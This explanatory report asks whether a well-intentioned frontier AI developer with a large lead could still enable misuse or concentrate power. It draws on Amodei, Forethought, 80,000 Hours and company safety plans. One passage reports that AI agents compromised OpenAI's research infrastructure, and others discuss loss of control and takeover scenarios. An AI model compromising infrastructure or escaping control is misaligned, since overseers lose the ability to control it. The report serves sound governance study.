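# Would a careful AI developer with a large lead still be a misuse or concentration-of-power risk?

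## The developer the question imagines

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains the most capable AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. Most worries about such organisations concern failings such as racing each other, skimping on testing, dodging regulators or ending up with the wrong person in charge. Suppose one developer has none of these failings. It pulls far ahead of the rest, works openly with its government, publishes a safety plan and keeps to it, and has leaders who want things to go well for everyone. Would people outside that developer still have good reason to fear it or object to it?

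At least one person who runs a frontier developer thinks the general worry is fair. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of "powerful AI", by which he means systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and run as millions of copies at once. After discussing authoritarian governments, he wrote that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves" (quoted in Axios, *Behind the Curtain*). He argued that AI companies control large datacentres, train the frontier models and know better than anyone how to use them, and that some have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, whom they could in principle "brainwash". He thought their governance deserved a lot of scrutiny.

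This warning applies to well-intentioned companies too, because they would have the same datacentres, models, expertise and reach, though the brainwashing does need somebody willing to do it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) noted in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that AI companies come only fourth among the actors Amodei worries about, behind the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with strong AI and other autocracies, and found the placing curious. Amodei put his concern more broadly in a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He worries that AI will soon be too capable for anyone to entrust it fully to either governments or companies, and he recalls the East India Company and the American Gilded Age, when companies grew strong enough to capture the state or to act like one.

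The worry is more than twenty years old. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), which builds on remarks Bostrom published in 2002, defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to block any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. Bostrom thought a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. It might end arms races, but a bad one would spoil a whole civilisation, because the usual remedies, such as emigration or a better-run neighbour, would no longer work. He named a decisive lead in AI as one way to create a singleton. OpenAI's 2018 charter included a version of the concern, promising to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". In 2024, there were calls to concentrate AI development on purpose. In June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*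 that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have its own project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at nearly all mental work. In November, the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. In January 2026, the researchers William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argued in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) that whoever builds AGI first might become a de facto world government.

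### Four conditions

Call the imagined developer the cooperative leader. It meets four conditions, and each of them excludes less than it seems to.

The developer in the question has a large lead, meaning that it is far ahead of the next developer in calendar time or in capability. A large lead removes the best-known excuse for recklessness. OpenAI wrote in its charter that it feared a late race "without time for adequate safety precautions", but a developer that is a year ahead can spend part of that year on testing. Rivals also limit the leader's power, because customers and governments can turn to them and their researchers can check the leader's claims. These limits weaken as the lead grows, and the lead may not stay the same size. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how the first project to automate AI research could set off an intelligence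 explosion, in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems, and leave close competitors far behind. A lead big enough to let its holder dominate everyone else is called a decisive strategic advantage, and the question doesn't specify how close the developer is to having one.

The imagined developer cooperates with government, which excludes a company that hides its best models or sets itself up against the state. The question does not specify which government, which part of it, or whether officials could refuse what the developer proposes. 80,000 Hours describes a fictional scenario in which the US government pools all American AI development under an Oversight Council. A company called Apex AI takes three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block an Apex merger, the council's economic models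 forecast collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped. Apex's systems secretly favour Apex, which a leader acting in good faith would never allow. But even without this hidden bias, officials would still be relying on Apex's models to judge Apex.

The developer publishes a safety plan, which sets out the dangers it tests for and what it will do if a test finds one, and it follows the plan even when that gets expensive. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes the usual mechanism as a set of "tripwire capabilities". Once a model has one of these abilities, the developer must tell somebody, add protections, or stop. But the plan can be wrong, and Amodei reports that Anthropic has repeatedly run into this problem with its own. He writes that when a developer gives itself a rigid list of requirements, the ones that hardly matter will very likely take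 up 95% of the compliance effort (presumably a figure of speech), while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. Following such a list faithfully does not address the risks it leaves out.

Finally, its leaders mean well. They do not want to rule anyone, and they do not use the technology to enrich their friends. This assumption rules out most of the plots that people think of first, but well-meaning leaders can still make mistakes. They can also want a quite different future from other well-meaning people, who lack the datacentres to pursue their own. The assumption does not cover the staff, some of whom have access to the same systems. It is the most generous of the four assumptions, and it holds until the report considers whether good intentions would last.

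All of these conditions describe how the developer behaves, and none gives anyone else the power to stop it. Cooperation comes closest, but a company can cooperate willingly with a body that has no power to compel it.

### What an obedient AI leaves in place

Much AI safety research is about misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Two other dangers would remain even if a developer solved misalignment. One is misuse, in which people direct an AI system to cause harm, whether they are outsiders or the developer's own staff. The other is concentration of power, in which a small group gains control over people who cannot check that control.

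Suppose the leader's AI always does exactly what its operators ask. An engineer with a grudge and the right password could misuse it by asking for a way into a hospital's computers, and the AI would provide one. Power could also become concentrated without anyone misusing the AI or being harmed. Suppose the chief executive, with good intentions, agrees to the government's request that the company's AI run the power grid, the tax office and the air defences. All three run better than before, but ten years later no official understands the systems well enough to take them back, and the company in effect decides how the country lives.

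In a similar thought experiment, Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses", 50 million of them, who follow instructions like mercenaries. He would still worry that terrorists might hire some of them, and that whoever built the country, perhaps a dictator or a "rogue corporate actor", might use it to dominate the world. Mowshowitz says more bluntly that if you control something that can take over, you can take over. Amodei classes this takeover as misuse, a label that fits a rogue better than a cooperative leader. A cooperative leader could end up in control without ever giving an order that anyone would call abusive, which is a reason to keep the terms "misuse" and "concentration of power" separate.

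Obedience makes matters worse in one respect, because a leader with an obedient AI workforce needs far fewer people. Until now, anyone who wanted to do something very big has needed many other people, who can refuse, leak or resign, and has had to persuade them that it was at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, 80,000 Hours points out, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. A developer could train its AI to refuse bad orders, which would help against the engineer with the grudge, but unless outsiders have a say, the leader would decide which orders are bad.

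### A company, a country or several

The cooperative leader could be a private company, and OpenAI's charter contains an early plan for producing one. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. The project would not have to be a company, but the plan does not require a government. It would also widen the project's lead, because a strong rival would now be working with it. By contrast, OpenAI's chief executive now rejects a future in which "a small handful of companies" control superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and wants democratic processes, "not just" AI labs, to settle the key decisions (Altman, 2026, *Our principles*).

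The leader could also be a national project that joins the state to private firms, as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended. The Commission asked Congress to give the executive branch money and multiyear contracting authority for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and to have the defence secretary give the project's supplies top priority. Aschenbrenner expected a similar arrangement, a joint venture of AI labs, cloud providers and government on terms like those between the Pentagon and Boeing, and probably not literal nationalisation.

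The last possibility is a consortium of states. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western companies. People often call such a project a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory, but Belfield thinks the comparison fails because frontier AI has far greater military uses than particle physics. He prefers the model of the F-35 fighter programme, in which allied countries share the costs and get access according to what they contribute, though he admits that the F-35 is notorious for running late and over budget. Forethought's rival model is Intelsat, the international organisation that built and owned a global satellite network.

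Belfield ranks the three forms on seven properties. The allied project comes first on five of them, including legitimacy, safety and resistance to misuse, second on security and last on feasibility. He ranks the national project below the private company on misuse, by which he means unethical use by whoever deploys the AI. These are his own judgments, and he says the field has no consensus. Aschenbrenner would put the national project well ahead of the company. He thinks trusting private chief executives with military power is the radical gamble, since courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders have held governments in check for hundreds of years. Belfield worries that a national project is itself a great concentration of power, which a government could turn against its own democracy.

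Amodei warns that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders to which trained professionals would be more likely to object. If he is right, part of the long record that Aschenbrenner relies on comes from a kind of army that AI may replace. The meaning of "cooperation with government" also depends on whether the leader is a company, a national project or a consortium. A company cooperates with a separate body that may say no. In a national project the government is one of the partners, so the condition is met almost by definition and gives outsiders little reassurance. In a consortium the member states can watch one another, but countries outside it don't get that protection. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill tentatively prefers an international project to the alternatives, but still names concentration of power among his main hesitations when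 he compares it with well-regulated private development.

### Three questions that get mixed up

Arguments about the cooperative leader tend to slide between three questions:

1. Could this developer do great harm?
2. Would its power over other people be wrong even if it never harmed anyone?
3. Is it worse than the alternatives that are actually available?

A reckless rival may well be worse, but that does not answer the objection that nobody elected the leader. Aschenbrenner writes that there are no good options and that The Project is the only sane one among them. He is comparing it with the alternatives, and does not argue that it would be safe or have a right to its power. Belfield counts a project as safe if it deploys a system only after rigorous testing has shown it to be safe. He treats proneness to misuse separately, though both bear on harm. Legitimacy, for him, depends on whether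 people can and do widely accept the process as fair, and whether the benefits spread. A project could therefore be safe and not prone to misuse, yet have little legitimacy.

The questions also call for different evidence. Judging the harm requires knowing what the systems can do, who has access to them, and how people in comparable positions have behaved. A spotless safety record would be strong evidence on that question, but it would do little to answer someone who thinks no private group should hold such power. The comparison depends on who else would be in front and what they would do with the position. Its answer can also conflict with the answers to the other two questions. 80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, but the first counter-argument it considers is that concentrating power might reduce other risks from AI. Someone could therefore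 consistently hold that the cooperative leader would probably hurt nobody, that it would have no right to its position, and that its lead would still be the best available outcome.

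## When a lead becomes too large to challenge

Forethought defines a decisive strategic advantage as one that would let its holder take complete control of the world. A developer might meet this definition for years without using the advantage, and outsiders might not know it had one.

Market dominance is much weaker than a decisive strategic advantage. A company that sold nine-tenths of the world's AI would be enormously rich, but it would still have to obey the courts, and a government could break it up. 80,000 Hours points out that no company today earns even 1% of the world's income, and no country earns more than a quarter. Being first isn't enough either. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but that didn't stop the Soviet Union from building one. Even great military superiority isn't enough if the weaker side can still do terrible damage. The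 United States spends several times as much on its armed forces as Russia does, but it can't dictate terms to Russia, which could destroy American cities in response. A decisive strategic advantage would have to remove that threat, perhaps by disabling the missiles before anyone could launch them.

A lead is therefore too large to challenge only when everyone else, acting together, could no longer stop the leader. It isn't obvious how an AI developer would ever meet such a demanding standard.

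### The first project as a world government

Forethought's argument that the first AGI project could become a world government is short enough to state in full, though MacAskill and Hadshar describe their paper as work in progress:

1. The project can make its AI do what it wants, and by default its own board decides what that is.
2. The AI sets off a large intelligence explosion. This quickly produces superintelligence, which gives the project a decisive strategic advantage.
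3. Nobody checks the project in time.
4. Therefore, for some period, the project decides what happens to the world.

Step 1 begins with someone writing the constitution or specification that the AI learns to follow. The obvious arrangement is to give the board the final say when the text is unclear or needs changing. The AI then helps build its successors, so control of the first system carries over to later ones.

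However, the project may fail to control its AI at all. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on its own research, that it did not yet know how to get safely to AI that fully improves itself and stays aligned. In July it had temporarily shut down part of its training system after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. If step 1 fails in this way, the board doesn't rule the world, but a superintelligence that nobody controls may be worse. A more hopeful objection is that a cooperative leader might give a court or a parliament a veto over changes to the AI's constitution, so that the board no longer has the final say. But MacAskill and Hadshar claim only that the board has control by default, so somebody would have to change that default while others could still successfully challenge the leader.

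Most sceptics reject the argument at step 2. The idea dates from 1965, when the mathematician Irving John Good reasoned that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work could design even better machines. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) retells this history unsympathetically. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that a project with superintelligence might automate 99% of the economy, raise an army very fast, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. They admit that this is speculative. In their view, the outcome depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is, how long it lasts and how far the project can manage without outside suppliers. They consider an explosion fairly likely, but say only that a very fast, long and concentrated one can't be ruled out.

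Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that AI is making AI research much easier, but argues that this does not lead to a fast takeoff. One reason for doubt is arithmetical. Suppose AI takes over a share *p* of research work and does it *s* times as fast as people did, while people do the rest at their old pace. If the tasks have to follow one another, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

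1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If AI does 80% of the work, research can go at most five times as fast, even if the AI does its part instantly. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to do at least 90%. OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of its researchers' effort and hold back everything else, and that a shortage of computing power may do the same. This limit explains why a company can automate much of its research and see only a modest increase in speed. It doesn't rule out an explosion in research speed, because AI may one day do the last tenth too.

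The best objection to step 3 comes from MacAskill and Hadshar themselves. They write that a private company is the least likely kind of project to become a world government, because its own government starts out with far more soldiers, can watch what the company does, and can take it over or threaten to. The objection is even stronger for a company that has already invited officials in. But a government that takes over the company also takes over its lead. MacAskill and Hadshar expect a hurried takeover of this kind, so their objection is a reason to doubt that a company would rule, but not a reason to doubt that power would be concentrated.

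A national project has no higher authority at home to restrain it. Other countries could still demand that it share the model's weights (the numbers learned in training, which let anyone with enough computers run the model), and threaten war or refuse to sell it chipmaking parts if it didn't. If those countries join the project as partners, it gains their armies and chip factories, and fewer outsiders are left to threaten it. The members could restrain one another, but the loss of outside pressure weakens the case for relying on cooperation alone to keep a leader in check.

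The check also has to come in time. 80,000 Hours expects the people who hold power today, including voters and the press, to defend it hard if they can tell what is going on, but says they might not be able to tell, for reasons such as secrecy and the speed of events. A cooperative leader would presumably deal with the secrecy by telling officials what its models can do, but it couldn't make a legislature that takes a year to pass a law do so in a month.

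Even if all the steps hold, the leading project could give its power away, for instance by publishing its models or handing the weights to political leaders, and a well-meaning project might do so. But MacAskill and Hadshar argue that the choice would belong to the project, and the rest of the world would depend on its decision.

### How a six-month lead grows

People usually state a lead in calendar time, which can be misleading once research speeds up. A lead can also be measured in months of ordinary progress, each equal to what the field achieved in a month before AI accelerated research. Suppose a developer is six months ahead when AI makes its research ten times as fast, and its rival gets no speed-up. In the next six months the leader makes 60 months of ordinary progress and the rival makes six, so the gap grows from six months to 6 + 60 − 6 = 60. In general, a developer that starts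 *L* months ahead and works *s* times as fast as its rival for *t* months ends up *L* + (*s* − 1)*t* months ahead. With a twofold speed-up, the gap after six months would be 12 months, which would put the rival at a disadvantage but not end the contest.

Now suppose the rival's research also becomes ten times as fast once it reaches the point where the leader's acceleration began, which takes six months. The table shows this tenfold case until the boost runs out, first for the leader and then for the rival. Positions are in months of ordinary progress from the rival's starting point.

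| Months since the leader sped up | What happens | Leader | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leader speeds up tenfold | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | Rival speeds up tenfold | 66 | 6 | 60 |
| 12 | Leader returns to the ordinary pace | 126 | 66 | 60 |
| 18 | Rival returns to the ordinary pace | 132 | 126 | 6 |

The rival is always where the leader was six months earlier, but for half a year that gap amounts to five years of progress at the ordinary pace. By comparison, GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, came out only about four years before the models of late 2026.

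The gap also closes again. If the explosion levels off at about the same point for everyone, the leader's advantage is temporary, and the leader has to turn it into something durable before it ends. A cooperative leader would not sabotage its rivals, but it might secure its position lawfully through what 80,000 Hours calls outgrowing the world. It would use a monopoly on the best AI to grow faster than everyone else until it owned nearly everything. But this is slow. A company that began with 1% of the world's output and doubled every year, while the rest of the world grew at 3% a year, would need about 14 years to reach 99%. If it grew tenfold every year, it would still need about four years, and the rival in the table would end its monopoly within 18 months.

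The arithmetic assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader, but researchers change jobs, publish papers and occasionally have their work stolen. It also equates progress in AI with power. A model 60 months ahead might design a much better missile defence in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to build it, and until then the other side's missiles would be as effective as before.

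### When rulers no longer need people

A second route to unchallengeable power is to replace the people a ruler depends on with AI, which requires neither an intelligence explosion nor superintelligence. Anyone with a big project has needed willing people, and an AI workforce removes that need. The same need has limited kings and presidents, who have depended on soldiers, officials and taxpaying workers. If AI can do those jobs, a ruler loses nothing when people refuse to do them.

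The sociologist Michael Mann divided social power into four sources: ideological, economic, military and political. Human cooperation matters to all four. Military power is the simplest case, and Amodei's drone army is an example. Economic power has depended on workers, who can strike. Governments have also had a selfish reason to look after their citizens, since healthy and educated people pay more tax. 80,000 Hours expects this reason to disappear if AI companies come to supply most tax revenue. Political power depends on officials, who can delay an order, leak it or resign over it. It also depends on elections, but a vote every four years does little to check something that changes every month. Ideological power has needed priests, teachers and journalists to persuade people. If most people get their news and advice from an AI assistant, whoever trains it can do some of that persuading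 directly. 80,000 Hours is unsure how well AI persuasion would work, since people may be harder to fool than some fear.

In Mann's account, the four sources of power can be converted into one another, as when a rich man pays for a politician's campaign, but different people often hold them. A senior police officer may have a lot of political power but not much money. This separation is a protection, because a person who dominates one source can still be opposed by people who hold the others. AI labour could weaken this protection, since the same models can write propaganda, run factories, fly drones and process permits, and one supplier could hold part of all four sources.

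But automation alone does not put the supplier in charge. If five developers offered equally good models, a government that disliked one could buy from another. Workers would still lose their leverage, but it would pass to the owners of AI and of capital in general, whose interests would often conflict. For a cooperative leader to gain that power itself, its models must be so much better that nobody can do without them, and it must be able to direct them after it has sold them. A defence ministry that ran the models on its own computers and controlled every update would not depend on the developer in this way. It would still have an army with no soldiers, so the original problem would remain, with the ministry holding the power instead of the developer.

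Human refusal has been an unreliable check on power. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, and it found enough people to do the killing. Most regimes have learned to overcome refusal with pay, fear or ideology. These methods take resources and sometimes fail, but an AI workforce would not require them. Other developments could work against the concentration of power. 80,000 Hours mentions that commercial competition could put very capable AI in everyone's hands, and that AI could make direct democracy practical by collecting people's preferences cheaply. Laws could also reserve certain posts for people.

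The two routes differ most in timing. An intelligence explosion might leave governments only months to respond, while replacing soldiers and civil servants would probably take years, because it involves factories, procurement and many reluctant institutions. More time makes a response easier, but when change is gradual, there may never be a moment when anyone feels the need to respond. In the earlier example, a company comes to run the power grid and the tax office without anyone seizing them, unlike in a plot by the company's staff.

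### How far ahead anyone was in 2026

The first thing to look for is AI doing AI research, and AI was doing a lot of it by 2026. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 working days of AI agents for every working day of its people. People had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. In November the company estimated that agents were finishing, without help, 46% of the tasks that would take a researcher two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate had risen from 13% to 35%. Researchers had also changed which tasks they handed over, so better delegation may explain part of the rise.

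These averages hide large differences between tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers OpenAI interviewed still complained about the agents' judgment. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. This matters for the bottleneck formula because people expected to keep ideas and judgment longer than any other part of research.

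METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the speed of progress at Anthropic directly. It estimated that the company's benchmark scores were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. As Salvaggio stresses, Anthropic commissioned the study shortly before selling shares to the public, and redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful. Taken at face value, the estimate puts Anthropic near the twofold case in the arithmetic above and far from the tenfold one.

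A more dramatic number came from OpenAI's figures on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model, before the later stages of its training, predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed these figures for METR. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February, seven times as fast.

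Putting a seven into the lead arithmetic would be a mistake, because pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing well (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The omission is large, since OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of ability, a gap due mostly to reinforcement learning (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Loss can also change without a matching change in ability. METR researchers noted in December that two capability indices showed no break in trend to match the sudden fall in loss (Techkoll 2026, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*). They tentatively suggest that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

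There is also a mundane explanation for the fall. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) observes that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated human research at once and use computing power that was already available. A burst like this would look like an explosion on a graph, then stop. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat, which seems right, although the interviews at OpenAI suggest that AI also contributed.

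Loss is also hard to compare between companies, which makes it less useful for judging who could become unchallengeable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes this to companies using different data and splitting text into different units. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their loss curves, but the curves don't show which company is ahead.

Other evidence suggests that the lead has passed from one company to another. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on a broad index of AI ability began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. In a late 2026 comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger traces that acceleration to OpenAI alone. Anthropic had a similar acceleration in late 2025, caught up, and took the lead. Each company sped up once,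 by a factor of about two, and nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speed-up came more from reinforcement learning than from AI agents helping with research. If so, OpenAI's advantage in method lasted about a year before a rival found the same method. This matches the lead arithmetic for a twofold speed-up and does not look like a decisive strategic advantage. Lambert sees two or perhaps three companies forming an oligopoly. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are mostly Chinese and only some months behind the strongest public models.

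Public models may be the wrong ones to compare, however. In late November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than any they had released. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. The models did not yet far surpass people in virtually every field, but an Anthropic mathematician had used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Some employees thought the companies should stop releasing their best models and keep them for internal use.

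At least two companies have such models, so the report is not evidence that either is about to pull far ahead of the other. But it does mean that outsiders cannot tell how large the lead is by comparing released models. It also shows how caution can create a lead over the public. Suppose a cooperative leader finds that its newest model is too dangerous to sell and, following its safety plan, keeps it in-house. Its researchers would keep using the model to build the next one, while its customers, its rivals and most of its government worked with something weaker.

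## Misuse by insiders and what a safety plan covers

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). A safety plan that keeps dangerous abilities away from the public may still leave the company's own staff free to use them.

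Insider misuse is harm that people do with an AI system they have permission to use. The insider might be an engineer, a contractor or the chief executive. Stealing a model is a different offence, and it is easier to write rules against because the thief takes something the company never meant to hand over.

### What three safety plans cover

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish safety plans. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) came out on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, which is old for this field, but OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that it "remains the foundation" of how the company manages the most serious risks. Google DeepMind lists version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April 17, as the latest. The table shows which dangers each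 plan covers.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Two thresholds | Tracked category | Misuse category |
| Cyberattack | No threshold | Tracked category | Misuse category |
| Loss of control | Threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Safeguards against misalignment, but no tracked category | Shares a category with AI research |
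| Automated AI research | Threshold | Tracked category | Shares a category with loss of control |
| Use inside the company | Public reports on the riskiest internal models | Safeguards against misalignment in internal use | Some oversight of internal deployment |
| Misuse by the company's leaders | Recommends limits to the whole industry, promises none | No category | No category |
| Misuse by a government customer | Recommends protection against state-backed users, promises none | No category | No category |

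The companies disagree about which risks belong on the list. Anthropic sets no threshold for cyberattacks, even though Amodei counts them among the four main risks in his essay on policy. OpenAI's first plan tracked persuasion, and its top threshold described a model that could get almost anyone to act on a belief contrary to their interests. The 2025 rewrite dropped the category, so a developer that followed it could build an AI more persuasive than any before it without crossing any of the plan's thresholds. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, an argument Mowshowitz found unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Five months after the rewrite, Google added "harmful manipulation" to its own plan, as iTnews reported in *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*.

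The last two rows of the table are nearly empty. Anthropic comes closest to filling them. Its policy recommends that once AI can greatly speed up research, a developer should make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the most access could not use it to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require rules for internal use and controls on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". But the policy lists these measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

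The plans in Anthropic's own column are more modest. The company wants to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by people and other AI systems, a state it calls "eyes on everything". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, as updated in October 2026, still listed this as a goal, with a target date of January 1, 2027. Watching insiders is also a weaker protection than restricting them, especially if the person being watched is in charge of whoever reads the records.

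According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the latest version of Google's plan raised the security standard for misuse risks and added measures against insider threats. Such a standard mainly stops employees from stealing the model, and does much less to restrict what a senior employee asks the model to do at work.

Laws and company rules also apply to insiders, even if the safety plan doesn't mention them. An engineer who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers commits a crime and would presumably be fired. But these rules work best against people who are plainly disobeying someone, and they give less protection against an executive whose instructions are, in practice, company policy.

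### Keeping a plan without being safe

A safety plan commits a developer to act only on the risks it names, and it also matters who decides whether the developer has kept its commitments. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. An assessment needs the approval of the board and the trust only if it relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create much of the risk anyway.

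Anthropic also promises to hire an outside reviewer about once a year to check that it has followed its procedures. Under the policy, this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a developer could pass every year with procedures designed to detect the wrong things.

The record of self-assessment is mixed. In 2024 Anthropic reported several lapses under the first version of its plan, such as finishing a round of tests three days late and leaving out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that they all posed minimal risk and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. The lapses do look small, and it was decent of the company to publish them, but it needed no one's permission to judge its own breaches or to relax a rule it had broken.

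A more serious lapse came to light in August 2026. Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these filters did not run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Contractors are insiders, a group that safety plans aimed at the public tend to leave out. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its own risk report, which shows that the duty to publish such reports has some value. The lapse also shows that a protection can exist on paper and in the product while a large group of users goes without it for eleven months.

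A developer that writes its own safety plan also decides when a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, if automation plausibly accounts for much of it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company might plausibly have crossed this threshold by mid-July, when Anthropic believed it had not. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report, though most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not yet been crossed. On November 10 Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in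 the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

Declaring a threshold before the evidence is complete is cautious, and a less careful company would have kept quiet. But outsiders had little to check the decision against, because Anthropic redacted METR's evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the company's stated reason, that the information could help other developers go faster, which may well be true. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of another review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It cut nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a reviewer who needs the company's consent to publish depends on the company's good behaviour, which is part of what the review is supposed to test.

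Reviewers make related complaints about the other plans. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* credits OpenAI with taking misalignment inside the company seriously, but objects that the plan "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises Google's plan for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

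### How Anthropic replaced a promise

Anthropic's plan used to contain a much stronger promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a specified set of protections before the release of a model whose abilities had passed a threshold. If the company could not put them in place at once, it would take interim measures to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

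Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, replaced this promise with safety goals, which Anthropic calls public goals rather than hard commitments, and detailed risk reports every three to six months. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the more demanding measures are in the second group. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

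Anthropic's main reason for giving up the promise was a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards and the others didn't, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research, so the world might end up less safe. This is a respectable argument, and many people would use it to defend having a cooperative leader at all. But Anthropic also wrote that the situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected to need to, and a promise cannot do much to restrain a developer that withdraws it before it becomes hard to keep.

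*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, took a kinder view, concluding that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company would not follow in practice. GovAI liked the new reports, though they still rest largely on what the company chooses to report about itself. It also worried that other developers would treat the change as an excuse to weaken their own plans. OpenAI had already loosened one of its promises. Until April 2025, it had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the rewrite as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most.

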